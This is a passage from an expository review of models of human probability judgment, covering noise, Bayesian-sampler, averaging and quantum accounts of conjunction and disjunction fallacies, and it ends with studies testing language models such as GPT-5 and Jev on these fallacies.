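Only the separate judgments, not the identities, can show whether people respond to the events or type the same number throughout. The students in Dublin plainly responded to the events. In the first experiment, their average judgments ranged from 0.17 for "thundery" to 0.75 for "cloudy".

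This weakens Costello and Watts's main conclusion, that the errors in four separate judgments could cancel only if people had access to the rules of probability. They argue that a rule of thumb couldn't adjust one error to offset another. But answering 50% to every question makes the errors cancel exactly, and requires no knowledge of probability. Two positive and two negative terms are enough, provided that each has the same surplus. Their argument is stronger when combined with the fact that the students' answers varied sensibly from event to event, but even then it doesn't show that noise in memory causes the errors. The Bayesian sampler predicts the same averages for all eight identities from a cautious prior, and some rules for averaging judgments can also make the errors cancel.

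The pattern also does not imply that anyone commits a conjunction or disjunction fallacy. The person who always answers 50% never does, because all of their answers are equal. Two judges can therefore match on all eight identities even if one often commits these fallacies and the other never does.

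## Competing explanations of the human pattern

Several different processes could produce the pattern in the eight identities. People may misread their memories, as Costello and Watts propose, hedge because they have few cases to go on, average the probabilities of the components, or combine probabilities by rules other than the classical ones. Mean judgments of single and combined events do little to distinguish some of these explanations, so researchers have turned to questions such as "If it is cold, how likely is rain?", to how much repeated answers vary, and to when people commit the conjunction fallacy.

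### The Bayesian sampler

If someone at a village fair has thrown one ball at a coconut and hit it, the share of past throws that hit is 100%, but the next throw isn't certain to hit. The share becomes a reliable estimate of the probability only after many throws. Zhu and colleagues note that the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes more than 25,000 observations to be practically certain that the share is within 0.02 of the true probability. Nobody remembers or imagines that many cases before answering a question.

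In the Bayesian sampler, a person recalls or imagines N cases, counts the number S in which the event happens, and then corrects for having so few. The correction adds β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't:

judgment = (S + β) / (N + 2β).

With one throw, one hit and β = 1, the judgment is 2/3 instead of 1.

The imaginary cases stand for a prior, which is what the person believes about the probability before considering any cases. The prior is a Beta(β, β) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. If β is 1, the person considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If β is smaller, they expect probabilities near 0 and 1 more often, and the correction is weaker. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from everyday language. They combined how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" appear in British texts with the numbers that people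 attach to these phrases, and got a β of 0.27.

If θ is the underlying probability in the person's mind, S averages Nθ, so

average judgment = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

This is the noise model's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). For example, if β = 1 and N = 8, d is 1/10. Someone whose underlying probability of rain is 0.30 will then answer (2.4 + 1)/10 = 0.34 on average, as if they had misread one memory in ten. The two models therefore predict the same averages for all eight identities.

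#### Hedging makes judgments more accurate but less coherent

In the noise model, shrinkage towards one half is a side effect of mistakes, but in the Bayesian sampler it is a sensible adjustment for limited evidence. Suppose that all probabilities are equally common and that a person bases each judgment on one case. If they report the share of cases in which the event occurred, which can only be 0 or 1, their average squared error is 0.167. Reporting 1/3 instead of 0 and 2/3 instead of 1 reduces the error to 0.056.

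This caution also makes their judgments incoherent. People add the same number of imaginary cases to each judgment, so they add twice as many to "rain and cold" and "rain without cold" together as to "rain", and their estimates for the parts sum to more than their estimate for the whole. A person could avoid this by dividing one set of imaginary cases equally among the four combinations of rain and cold. "Rain" would then get half of them, "rain and cold" a quarter and "rain or cold" three quarters. Zhu and colleagues show that all the identities would then average zero.

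Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use the same prior for every event because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or compound. Winning at a coconut stall, for example, may require only knocking the coconut off, or it may also require the coconut to survive the fall. This explanation is plausible, but using the same prior for every event means that the Bayesian sampler is not fully Bayesian, because its priors for different questions contradict one another.

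The size of the errors is also somewhat hard to explain with the sampler. Zhu and colleagues limit β to at most 1, so d can't exceed 1/3, its value when β is 1 and people consider only one case. With β at 1, the Dublin students' average of about 0.25 would mean they considered only two cases per question. With the β of 0.27 estimated from everyday language, even one case would give a d of only 0.18. The rough estimate of 0.36 for judgments of future events is above the 1/3 limit.

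### Telling caution from noise

#### Conditional probabilities

The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the probability that it is icy if it is frosty. In the noise model, a person searches memory for frosty days, misreading some, and then counts how many of the days they found seem icy, again misreading some. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only frosty days, counts the icy ones and applies the usual correction.

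This changes the predictions for another kind of identity. The probability of ice must equal the part that comes from frosty days plus the part that comes from days without frost:

P(icy) = P(icy if frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy if not frosty) × P(not frosty).

The noise model predicts that people's average judgments satisfy this rule exactly. Whenever someone classifies a day as icy, correctly or not, they also classify it as either frosty or not frosty, so the icy days in those two groups add up to all the days they classified as icy.

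The Bayesian sampler predicts an error when the events are closely linked. Suppose that 8% of days are both icy and frosty, 2% are only icy and 2% are only frosty. With d at 0.1, a person judges the probability of ice and of frost to be 0.18 each, of ice on a frosty day to be 0.74, and of ice on a day without frost to be 0.12. Averaging the last two judgments, weighted by the judged probabilities of frost and no frost, gives 0.23, which is 0.05 more than the direct judgment of ice. For two common events that are just as closely linked, the weighted average is 0.05 less than the direct judgment.

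Zhu and colleagues tested this with four identities of this kind, using data from the 59 people who judged "icy" and "frosty" (the rare pair) and "normal" and "typical" (the common pair). All four identities were above zero for the rare pair. For the common pair, three were below zero and the fourth did not differ reliably from zero. None of these identities contains the word "or", so the possible misreading of "normal or typical" can't explain the result. In the experiment with 84 people and more loosely linked events, seven of the eight tests favoured a value of zero and one was inconclusive. The noise model predicts zero, but the sampler's predictions were also too close to zero for this experiment to distinguish the two models.

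Zhu and colleagues then fitted the models to each person's average answers. The Bayesian sampler fitted best for 40 of the 59 people in the first experiment and 52 of the 84 in the second. The noise model fitted best for 18 people in the first experiment and 32 in the second.

These results support the sampler's account of conditional judgments more than its account of shrinkage. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, someone could imagine only frosty days and still misread some of them as icy. A noise model that allowed for this would make the same average predictions as the Bayesian sampler for every question in these experiments.

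#### How much answers vary

The two models also predict different amounts of variation when the same person answers a question repeatedly. In the noise model, the mistakes occur while the person is counting, so the count varies even for an event that never happens. In the Bayesian sampler, the person counts correctly and then applies a fixed correction. With eight cases and d at 0.1, the models give:

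| Underlying probability | Average judgment in both models | Standard deviation, noise model | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

In both models, a graph of the variance against the average judgment is an upside-down U that peaks at one half. If m is the average judgment, the variance is m(1 − m)/N in the noise model and [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N in the Bayesian sampler. In *The samplr package*, Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) distinguish the models by the ends of the curve, which move towards the middle with fewer samples in the Bayesian sampler but not in the noise model.

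The table describes a noise model in which people draw a few cases at random. Costello and Watts originally assumed that people count every record in memory, so only the misreading varies. The variance is then the same for all events, and the curve is flat.

In 2023, Joakim Sundh, Zhu, Chater and Sanborn compared the models using the relation between the mean and variance of judgments, in both existing and new data. They found the upside-down U, and its position fitted a small number of samples adjusted by a prior, as in the Bayesian sampler. This is better evidence for caution rather than noise than the conditional judgments are, because changing how people search their memories would not remove the difference.

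Earlier fits to individual answers had been less clear. When Zhu and colleagues allowed at most 17 samples per judgment, the Bayesian sampler fitted more people in both experiments. With larger samples allowed, the models did about equally well in the first experiment, and the noise model did better in the second. Rounding may have affected this comparison. A person who always rounds to 70 looks very consistent. The Bayesian sampler can reproduce that consistency only with a large sample, which removes most of the shrinkage.

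Neither model handles certainty well. People almost always give a probability of 1 that something is water if it is H₂O. With β = 1 and eight samples, the Bayesian sampler never gives an answer below 0.10 or above 0.90. The noise model can give extreme answers, but not consistently. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues make the same objection to the noise model in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (2024), using the example of a flying cat made of cheese. People probably answer such questions by reasoning about what the words mean instead of counting cases. To check whether such reasoning could explain their own results, Zhu and colleagues excluded everyone who had given any extreme answers, and the results were similar.

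### Why coherent people also judge more accurately

For a fixed number of samples, the Bayesian sampler gives up coherence for accuracy, but people who take more samples improve on both because they have more evidence and need less correction. With β = 1, three judgments that should sum to 1 will sum to 1.33 on average if the person takes one sample for each, and to 1.08 if they take ten. The model is therefore consistent with the poker study's finding that more coherent people are also more accurate.

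Zhu and colleagues simulated the poker study by assuming that each player took either one sample or ten, with 70% of novices and occasional players taking one sample, compared with 10% of experts. The simulation reproduced the experts' greater coherence and accuracy as well as the positive correlations within each group. They chose these proportions to match the data, so the simulation shows only that differences in sample size could explain the link. Differences in how often people misread their memories could presumably explain it too.

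Knowledge of poker does not seem to explain the link. The link also appeared among novices, and it barely changed when the researchers allowed for how recently people had played or how well they understood gambling. People were also as coherent and accurate about cards as about coloured balls. Most noticed that the two tasks were much the same, but the 32 who thought the tasks differed showed no difference between them either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that mental capacity or motivation leads some people to consider more cases, though they measured neither directly.

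The simulation also helps to explain why earlier studies found so little evidence that coherence and accuracy are related. In one study, 125 economists gave four probabilities about prostate cancer. Under the Bayesian sampler, the expected correlation between coherence and accuracy in that study was only 0.09, with a 21% chance of a significant result. Another study, of 35 students who forecast snooker matches, found positive correlations, but two of its three measures of coherence would correlate positively with accuracy even if the answers were random. The third measure doesn't have this flaw, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.39, close to the simulated 0.42.

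Expertise improved doctors' accuracy but not their coherence. The sampler is consistent with this if training corrects the underlying probabilities without increasing the number of cases that doctors consider.

### How noise can produce conjunction fallacies

Shrinkage that is the same for every judgment brings probabilities closer together but never reverses their order. If rain is more likely than "rain and cold" in someone's mind, their average judgment of rain will be higher too. Both models therefore need something else to explain the conjunction fallacy.

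One possible explanation is random variation in people's judgments. Someone whose judgments average 0.34 for rain and 0.26 for "rain and cold" will sometimes give a low answer for rain and a higher one for "rain and cold". This should happen most often when the averages are close, which requires one component to be unlikely and the other to be likely and usually present when the unlikely one is. Costello and Watts point out that people commit more fallacies with such pairs. The Linda problem includes such a pair if most bank tellers who fit her description are feminists.

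However, if the shrinkage is equal, random variation can produce a fallacy at most half the time, because even two judgments with the same average would each be the higher one equally often. In the original Linda problem, more than 80% of people committed the fallacy. Costello and Watts attribute this to confusing features of the problem, and say that better-controlled experiments find rates between 10% and 50%. But when Tversky and Kahneman offered real money for bets on rolls of a die, a task that avoids the word "probable", 65% of people still chose the longer sequence. Equal shrinkage also can't explain the estimates for "-ing" words, where the typical answers were in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues attribute that result to which words people sample rather than to how they correct for small samples.

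#### More noise for combined events

In the extended noise model, people misread combined events more often than single ones. In the Bayesian sampler, they check two things in each sample, so they draw fewer samples in the same time. In both models, judgments of combined events are therefore pulled more strongly toward 0.5. If d in the weather example is 0.1 for single events and 0.25 for combined ones, the Bayesian sampler with β = 1 draws eight samples for "rain" but only two for "rain and cold".

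| | Coherent probability | d = 0.1 for all events | d = 0.25 for combined events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Rain and cold | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Rain or cold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Addition law (should be 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |

The average judgment is now slightly higher for "rain and cold" than for "rain", so more than half of people may commit the fallacy. But the addition law no longer holds, because the average for "rain and cold" rises while the average for "rain or cold" stays at 0.50. This error would be positive for two likely events, so errors can cancel out when researchers average over many pairs. An average near zero, like the one in Dublin, doesn't rule out extra noise.

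The Linda problem requires much less extra noise. If the underlying probabilities are 0.05 for bank teller and 0.04 for feminist bank teller, a d of 0.1 raises the average estimate for bank teller to 0.14, and a d of 0.11 is enough to raise the average for feminist bank teller slightly higher. But with averages this close, random variation would keep the fallacy rate near 50%. A rate above 80% requires either considerably more noise for feminist bank teller or answers that vary very little.

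Extra shrinkage also makes fallacies less common for likely events, because it lowers the average judgment of "rain and cold" when that combination has a probability above one half. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people commit the fallacy in this range too. They also object that these models can't explain double fallacies, in which people judge "A and B" more likely than either event. That seems too strong, because extra shrinkage can produce double fallacies when both events are unlikely and almost always occur together. Suppose two events each have a probability of 0.30 and occur together with a probability of 0.29. If d is 0.1 for the single events and 0.2 for the combination, the average judgment is 0.34 for each event and 0.37 for the combination. Double fallacies with two likely events would still have to come from random variation.

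The explanation also works only if people consider new cases for each question. Someone who judged "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" from the same imagined women, and counted correctly, could never find more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Reusing cases should be easiest when people compare two statements side by side, yet people commit the fallacy more often in such comparisons than when they give numerical estimates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of the cases they imagined, and that they may consider fewer cases when they don't need to give a precise number.

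#### The violinist and the umbrella

In 2016, Crupi and Tentori argued that the noise model could not explain some of their results on confirmation. In the violinist problem, people thought that a mountaineer with a violin degree was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons. Yet they judged "mountaineer who gives music lessons" more probable than "mountaineer who owns an umbrella". These judgments are inconsistent because both combinations include the same probability of being a mountaineer. If noise only shrinks every judgment towards one half, the averages can't contradict each other like this.

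Costello and Watts replied that their model can explain the violinist result and all the others their critics had raised. It can produce the violinist result because conditional judgments involve misreading twice. Few violinists are mountaineers, so most of the people someone recalls as mountaineers may be misread cases. Most of those misread cases own umbrellas, so umbrellas will seem very common among mountaineers regardless of how many real mountaineers own one.

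But this explains only the conditional judgments. The average judgments of the combinations would come out as they did only if the person's memory contained more violin-playing mountaineers who give lessons than who own umbrellas, or if people misread the combination with lessons more often. Neither seems likely. The Bayesian sampler treats conditional judgments like any others, so Zhu and colleagues accept that it can't produce this result at all without a richer account of how people sample.

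The confirmation account also conflicts with some data. Zhu and colleagues cite results in which fallacies were less common when confirmation was stronger. The fallacy rate instead depended on how the probability of the combination compared with that of the single event, as both sampling models predict.

### Averaging also satisfies the addition law

Nilsson, Juslin and Anders Winman replied to Costello and Watts in 2016 that averaging, a simple rule of thumb, produces the same results. Suppose someone estimates the probabilities of both "A and B" and "A or B" as the average of the probabilities of A and B. With rain at 0.30 and cold at 0.40, both answers are 0.35. The addition law then holds exactly, because 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.35 + 0.35, and it would hold for any other pair of events.

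Equal weights are not necessary either. In the version that Nilsson and his colleagues favour, people give more weight to the less likely component for "and" and to the more likely one for "or". If the weight is the same in both cases, say 0.80, the two answers still divide up the same total. The table applies averaging to the weather example and to Linda, with A for rain or bank teller and B for cold or feminist:

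| | Weather, equal weights | Weather, weight 0.80 | Linda, weight 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| A or B | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| A and not B | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| B and not A | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Balanced identities (Z1, Z2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One surplus term (Z3 to Z6) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Two surplus terms (Z7, Z8) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

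Every column has the 0:1:2 ratio that Costello and Watts took as evidence for noisy but coherent probabilities. Someone who averages the two events' probabilities with equal weights gets the same scores as someone who answers 50% to everything, although the averager's answers depend on the events. The averager also commits both a conjunction and a disjunction fallacy whenever the two events differ in probability.

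With unequal weights, the error depends on the probabilities of the events. When the weight is 0.80, an identity with one surplus term misses by 0.20 plus 0.60 times the smallest of the probabilities of A, B, not A and not B. The error therefore ranges from 0.20, when one event is certain or impossible, to 0.50, when both events have a probability of 50%. Under constant noise, the predicted error is the same for every pair. Comparing pairs that include a very rare or very common event with pairs whose events are both close to 50% could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

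The errors in Dublin varied from pair to pair, which is evidence against constant noise. But the four identities with one surplus term also differed widely within a single pair, "cloudy" and "rainy". Averaging with the same weight for "and" and "or" therefore also fails, because it predicts that these four will be equal for any one pair. Different weights for "and" and "or" would let them differ, but then the addition law would not hold exactly.

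#### When fallacies are rare

Fallacy rates provide better evidence against averaging. An average is always above the lower of two unequal numbers, so people who average should commit a conjunction fallacy with almost every pair, but many pairs rarely produce one. Nilsson and his colleagues therefore add random variation to the averaging model, which sometimes pushes the judgment of "A and B" below the judgments of both components. This could reduce the fallacy rate towards chance, but Zhu and colleagues point out that some pairs have rates reliably below that. The sampling models allow this when "A and B" is much less likely than either event alone.

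Random variation should also have opposite effects under the two accounts. If people average, those whose answers vary more should commit fewer fallacies, because variation sometimes disrupts a rule that otherwise always produces them. If people count cases, those with noisier memories should commit more. The correlation between d and fallacies in Dublin seems to favour counting, but part of that correlation was automatic. A better test would measure each person's variation separately, by asking the same questions several times.

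Some findings fit averaging better than they fit representativeness. Costello and Watts describe a 1991 study by Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen in which people often committed the conjunction fallacy about imaginary aliens, for whom they had no stereotypes. People also committed it when the two statements were about different individuals, for example that Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist. Costello and Watts use these results to argue against representativeness, but the results don't favour noise over averaging, since people can average any two numbers.

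### Quantum probability

Quantum models drop the assumption that people's underlying probabilities follow the classical rules. They use the mathematics that physicists apply to measurements on particles, but do not assume that the brain relies on quantum physics. In 2011, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues used this mathematics to explain the conjunction and disjunction fallacies.

In a simple version, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length one, and each possible answer is a direction. To judge an answer, the person projects the arrow onto that direction, as if casting its shadow there. The probability is the square of the shadow's length. If the angle between the arrow and that direction is small, the shadow is long and the answer seems likely.

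Suppose that after someone reads about Linda, their arrow lies 20 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", with 60 degrees between the two answers. The probabilities are cos²(20°) = 0.88 for feminist and cos²(80°) = 0.03 for bank teller. For "feminist and bank teller", the person can't consider both questions at once, so they first project the arrow onto "feminist" and then project the result onto "bank teller". This gives a probability of 0.88 × cos²(60°) = 0.22, about seven times that of bank teller alone. In psychological terms, once people think of Linda as a feminist, they find it easier to imagine her as a bank teller.

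The result depends on which event comes first. Starting with "bank teller" would give 0.03 × 0.25, which is less than 0.01 and not a fallacy. Busemeyer and colleagues assume that people start with the likelier event. The second projection can only lower the probability, so "A and B" is never more probable than the likelier event, and the model rules out double conjunction fallacies. For "feminist or bank teller", the model subtracts from 1 the probability that Linda is neither, again starting with the likelier part. This gives 0.76, below the 0.88 for "feminist", which is a single disjunction fallacy. The model also rules out double disjunction fallacies.

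The same idea can explain why the order of two questions sometimes changes people's answers. But Huang and colleagues, who include Busemeyer, acknowledge that the 2011 model can't explain the errors in some of the identities. Zhu and colleagues report that the noise model fitted better when Costello and Watts compared the two models on several identities, such as Z5 and Z6. If someone judges "feminist and bank teller" and "feminist and not bank teller" by starting with "feminist" both times, the two probabilities must sum exactly to the probability of "feminist", but people's judgments usually sum to more.

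#### The quantum sequential sampler

Huang and colleagues therefore combined quantum probability with a separate account of how people turn a probability into an answer. In their quantum sequential sampler, the underlying probabilities can be classical, quantum or anything in between, depending on the person. The person then takes samples one after another and adjusts their answer as they go. They don't decide in advance how many samples to take, so time pressure or boredom can end the process early.

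The second stage makes the model much more flexible. Imannezhad and colleagues explain that it allows a mismatch between the underlying state and the answer, which makes double conjunction and disjunction fallacies possible. It also allows the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to more than one, whereas the noise model and the Bayesian sampler both predict an average sum of exactly one, whatever the noise or the number of samples.

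Huang and colleagues tested the quantum model on a large set of judgments about the 2020 American presidential election. Most people's probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state summed to more than 100%, and double fallacies were common. According to Imannezhad and colleagues, the quantum model consistently generalised better across these judgments than the Bayesian sampler. Huang and Busemeyer later added the noise model to the comparison. People who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers committed fewer fallacies and violated the identities less. The quantum model captured this trend best, although Huang and Busemeyer found limitations in it.

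This success is hard to attribute to quantum probability in particular. Any model that requires complementary judgments to sum to one on average will fit these data badly, even if it handles "and" correctly. The quantum model's advantage could therefore come mostly from its second stage. A fairer test would add the same second stage to a model with purely classical probabilities and measure how much worse it fits.

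Huang and colleagues also had to change Zhu and colleagues' Bayesian sampler before they could fit it, so they tested a slightly different model. In the original, a person who draws five samples can give only six different answers, and the model treats any other answer as impossible. Huang and colleagues assumed that people report a random draw from their updated beliefs rather than the average. This change makes answers vary more but leaves the average judgment the same.

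The topic of the questions may also matter. Huang and colleagues chose the election questions after pilot studies because they expected these questions to produce fallacies. They expect weather judgments to follow the classical rules more closely. People can recall rainy, cold days from the thousands of days they have seen, but each election happens only once, so they have to imagine its outcomes, and imagining one may change how they think about the next.

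## Language models on conjunction and disjunction questions

The first tests of language models on conjunctions used the Linda problem. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, made the same error as most people. This result was hard to interpret because many books and articles discuss Linda. A model trained on them might judge probabilities as people do, or might only repeat what people have written about the problem.

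Later studies changed the wording of the questions. In 2024 Pengda Wang and colleagues examined whether models judge by representativeness, and Bowen Jiang and colleagues reported that models' answers depended on surface patterns of words. Milena Chadimová and colleagues modified the Linda problem by substituting meaningless codes for the words that seemed to trigger the error, and models broke the conjunction rule less often. This result fits either representativeness or reliance on surface patterns, because replacing "feminist" with a code removes both the resemblance to Linda and the familiar wording.

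According to Imannezhad and colleagues' summary, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often committed conjunction or disjunction fallacies and sometimes did worse than people, while GPT-4 made fewer of these errors. These early models are now obsolete. Few of the early studies distinguished single fallacies from double ones, or checked whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to one.

### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

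Shortly before the 2020 American presidential election, Huang and colleagues collected 78 judgments from each of 1,451 Americans. Each person answered questions about three states, either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The first six questions were each about one candidate winning one state. Another 12 joined two results with "and" (Biden wins Ohio and Missouri), 12 joined them with "or", and 12 were conditional (Biden wins Michigan if Trump wins Missouri). People answered each of these 36 combined questions twice, once with the two results in each order. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100.

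Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They ran one session with the model for each of the 553 people who had received the combined questions grouped by pair of states. Each session began with a sentence such as "You are a 54-year-old female with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio". The model received the same instructions as the people, which were to give first impressions and to answer as if it did not yet know who had won. The sessions produced 43,134 estimates.

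| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgments with a conjunction fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "And" judgments with a double fallacy | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| "Or" judgments with a disjunction fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| "Or" judgments with a double fallacy | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| Average miss, both candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average miss, all four results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
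| Correlation between the two kinds of fallacy | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Both misses are absolute distances from 1. To calculate the correlation, Imannezhad and colleagues scored each fallacy by its size and averaged the scores for each person or session.

#### The people's answers

The human participants' fallacy rates are high, but moving the slider at random would produce even higher ones, 67% for the conjunction fallacy and 33% for the double conjunction fallacy. As with Carlson and Yates's rankings, the rates alone therefore don't show a systematic bias.

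The sums are better evidence of a bias. Leaving other candidates aside, two states can produce four results (Trump wins both, Biden wins both, or they win one each in either of two ways), and the four probabilities should sum to 1. People missed by 1.25 on average. A sum can fall short by at most 1, so a miss of this size means that the total was far too high, at about 2.25, or 56% for each result. People would have missed by less if they had answered 50% to every question (a miss of 1) or tossed a coin between 0% and 100% for each one (an average miss of 1.125).

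Shrinkage towards one half can't explain the average total of 2.25, because it can never lift that total above 2. Averaging might explain it. If people judge each combination as the plain average of its two single-state judgments, the four combinations have the same total as the four single-state judgments. The sum of people's judgments for the two candidates in a state differed from 1 by about 0.25 and was usually higher, so the total for the four combinations would be about 2.5. Giving more weight to the less likely result would lower the total, perhaps to near 2.25. This is only a rough fit, and averaging would still need random variation to produce so many double fallacies.

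#### Why GPT-5 made single errors and almost no double ones

GPT-5's rate of 18.8% counts any excess, even one percentage point, and the questions left little room for error. On average, GPT-5 gave Trump about a 91% chance in Missouri and a 30% chance in Michigan. If Trump won Michigan, he would almost certainly win Missouri too, so the chance of his winning both should be only just below 30%. Answering 30% for Michigan and then 31% for both states several dozen questions later would count as a conjunction fallacy. A double fallacy would require an answer above 91% for both states. Small shifts between answers could therefore produce many single fallacies and hardly any double ones. They would also explain why the fallacy rate depended strongly on which three states the questions were about.

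Imannezhad and colleagues interpret the pattern differently, as a sign that GPT-5 reasons like the 2011 quantum model rather than like a person with less noise. They point out that this model allows single fallacies, rules out double ones, satisfies complementarity and predicts that the two kinds of fallacy occur together.

A simpler explanation for the correlation of 0.97 is that GPT-5's answers roughly obeyed the addition law. Suppose it gives Trump a 91% chance of winning Missouri, 30% Michigan and 32% both. Under the addition law, "Trump wins at least one of them" must then get 91 + 30 − 32 = 89%. The conjunction is 2 points higher than Michigan alone, which is a conjunction fallacy, and the disjunction is 2 points lower than Missouri alone, which is a disjunction fallacy. For any judge who obeys the addition law, each conjunction fallacy comes with a disjunction fallacy of the same size,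 whatever process produced the numbers. The nearly identical rates of 18.8% and 18.7% fit this explanation. Imannezhad and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5 obeyed the addition law, so this remains an inference. They do accept that the correlation could have arisen because GPT-5 rarely erred, and that settling the matter would require a task on which it errs often.

The correlation of 0.03 among people is harder to explain. If people differed mainly in how noisy their judgments were, those who committed many conjunction fallacies should also have committed many disjunction fallacies, as the students in Dublin did. But people may also differ in how high they set the slider for combined events. Higher settings produce more conjunction fallacies and fewer disjunction fallacies, which could cancel out the positive correlation produced by noise.

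#### Personas, memory and a known result

The personas' age, gender and education had no clear effect on GPT-5's fallacy rates, apart from a weak interaction between gender and education. The 553 sessions are therefore more like one respondent answering 553 times than 553 different respondents. This doesn't cast doubt on the very large gap between GPT-5 and people, but GPT-5's narrow spread is not evidence of how much language models differ from one another.

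Memory probably mattered more. At each question, GPT-5's context included the opening instructions and its seven most recent answers. Imannezhad and colleagues chose seven as a rough match for human working memory and expected the choice to have only minor effects. But the six single-state questions came first, so they all fit in this window. When GPT-5 estimated Trump's chance in Ohio after Biden's, it could subtract the earlier answer from 100. The combined questions were grouped by pair of states, so the context probably often included its answers for the other results in that pair too.

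By contrast, the single-state answers were no longer available to GPT-5 when it reached most of the combined questions. The design therefore helped it satisfy complementarity but gave it little help with the conjunction rule, which may be why it satisfied complementarity almost perfectly but broke the conjunction rule nearly a fifth of the time. People had a similar advantage because they also answered the single-state questions close together, but they still missed complementarity by 0.25. Running the sessions again with no memory, and with complete memory, would show how much of GPT-5's coherence comes from having its earlier answers available.

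GPT-5's training data presumably included the result of the 2020 election. Imannezhad and colleagues had told it to ignore the result, and it gave Trump a 55% chance of winning Georgia, which Biden won, so it did not simply report what had happened. To test the effect of this knowledge, they ran 100 of the personas on the 2028 election, with an unnamed Democrat and an unnamed Republican. The rates fell to 12.9% for conjunction fallacies and 14.7% for disjunction fallacies, so knowing the result can't explain GPT-5's low rates in the 2020 version.

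One remaining difference between the two groups is that GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which can work through a problem in hidden text before it answers. The researchers left this feature at its default, medium setting, so GPT-5 may have done some arithmetic at every question, whereas people who follow an instruction to give a first impression probably do none.

### Familiar and altered problems

Other recent models also break the conjunction rule only occasionally. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) mainly tests whether models judge good outcomes too likely, but it includes 50 items that test whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. Five models (Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large and the Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) broke the rule in 0% to 10% of cases. Three of them answered in ten languages. The rate was 0.5% for Sonnet and 8.5% for Haiku, and it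 varied little between languages, which makes it unlikely that the models had only learned to recognise certain English phrases.

Cho and Koshiyama also gave the same five models 96 items in which the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker in steps, so the probability should have moved steadily in one direction. Although the models were coherent on the previous rule, they moved the probability the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects a single comparison more easily than a series of judgments that must be consistent with each other.

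The results for Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, show how much a test can depend on one familiar problem. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev whether it was more probable that a person has a certain occupation or that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. They used the original problem from the literature and an edited version with the same structure, which they wrote to find out whether good performance extends beyond well-known wording. They put each version to Jev 500 times, half with the conjunction listed first and half with it second.

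| | Original problem | Edited problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Probability on the correct option, listed first | 93.6% | 2.9% |
| Probability on the correct option, listed second | 86.5% | 2.2% |

Jev answered the edited problem wrong every time, although the confidence score it returns with each choice averaged about 95%.

Imperatrice and colleagues say their result doesn't establish the obvious explanation, that Jev had learned the answer to the famous problem but not the rule behind it. The 1,000 responses are also less evidence than they seem, because Jev made the same choice every time, so they amount to a comparison of just two problems. The paper does not print the edited wording, so readers can't tell from it whether the edit also made the added detail more fitting or the question less clear.

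A follow-up used 30 new scenarios that varied in subject, language, wording, grammatical quality and how plausible the added detail was. Jev wrongly chose the conjunction in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was wrong every time on nine scenarios and right every time on eleven, so it was not choosing at random, although random choice would give a similar overall rate. Because those eleven scenarios were new, memory of the original problem can't be the only source of Jev's correct answers.

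The order of the options also affected Jev's accuracy. Jev was right 40% of the time when the conjunction came first and 52% when it came second, and in two scenarios reversing the order changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. A respondent who applied the conjunction rule, or judged only by how well each statement fits the person, would give the same answer in either order. At least some of Jev's errors therefore have a different cause from the errors Tversky and Kahneman described in people.

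Jev's developers built it for quick decisions, so its results may not apply to models that can reason before they answer. The results do show that success on the original Linda problem is weak evidence that a model avoids the conjunction fallacy in general. The election questions avoid this difficulty because they have no famous answer, but they also lack the character sketch that makes the wrong answer to the Linda problem tempting.

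### Separate and joint questions

A fairer test of current models would keep the sketch but use new people and details. Jhang (2026) wrote 20 such problems for *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. One describes Tomasz, who is 34 and hikes nearly every weekend with a camera and a field guide, noting every bird species he sees. The statement that fits him is that he belongs to a local birdwatching club, and the less likely one is that he drives a long-haul truck. Models judged how likely each statement was, as well as the two joined by "and" and the two joined by "or". They made these four judgments either in separate sessions or together in one response.

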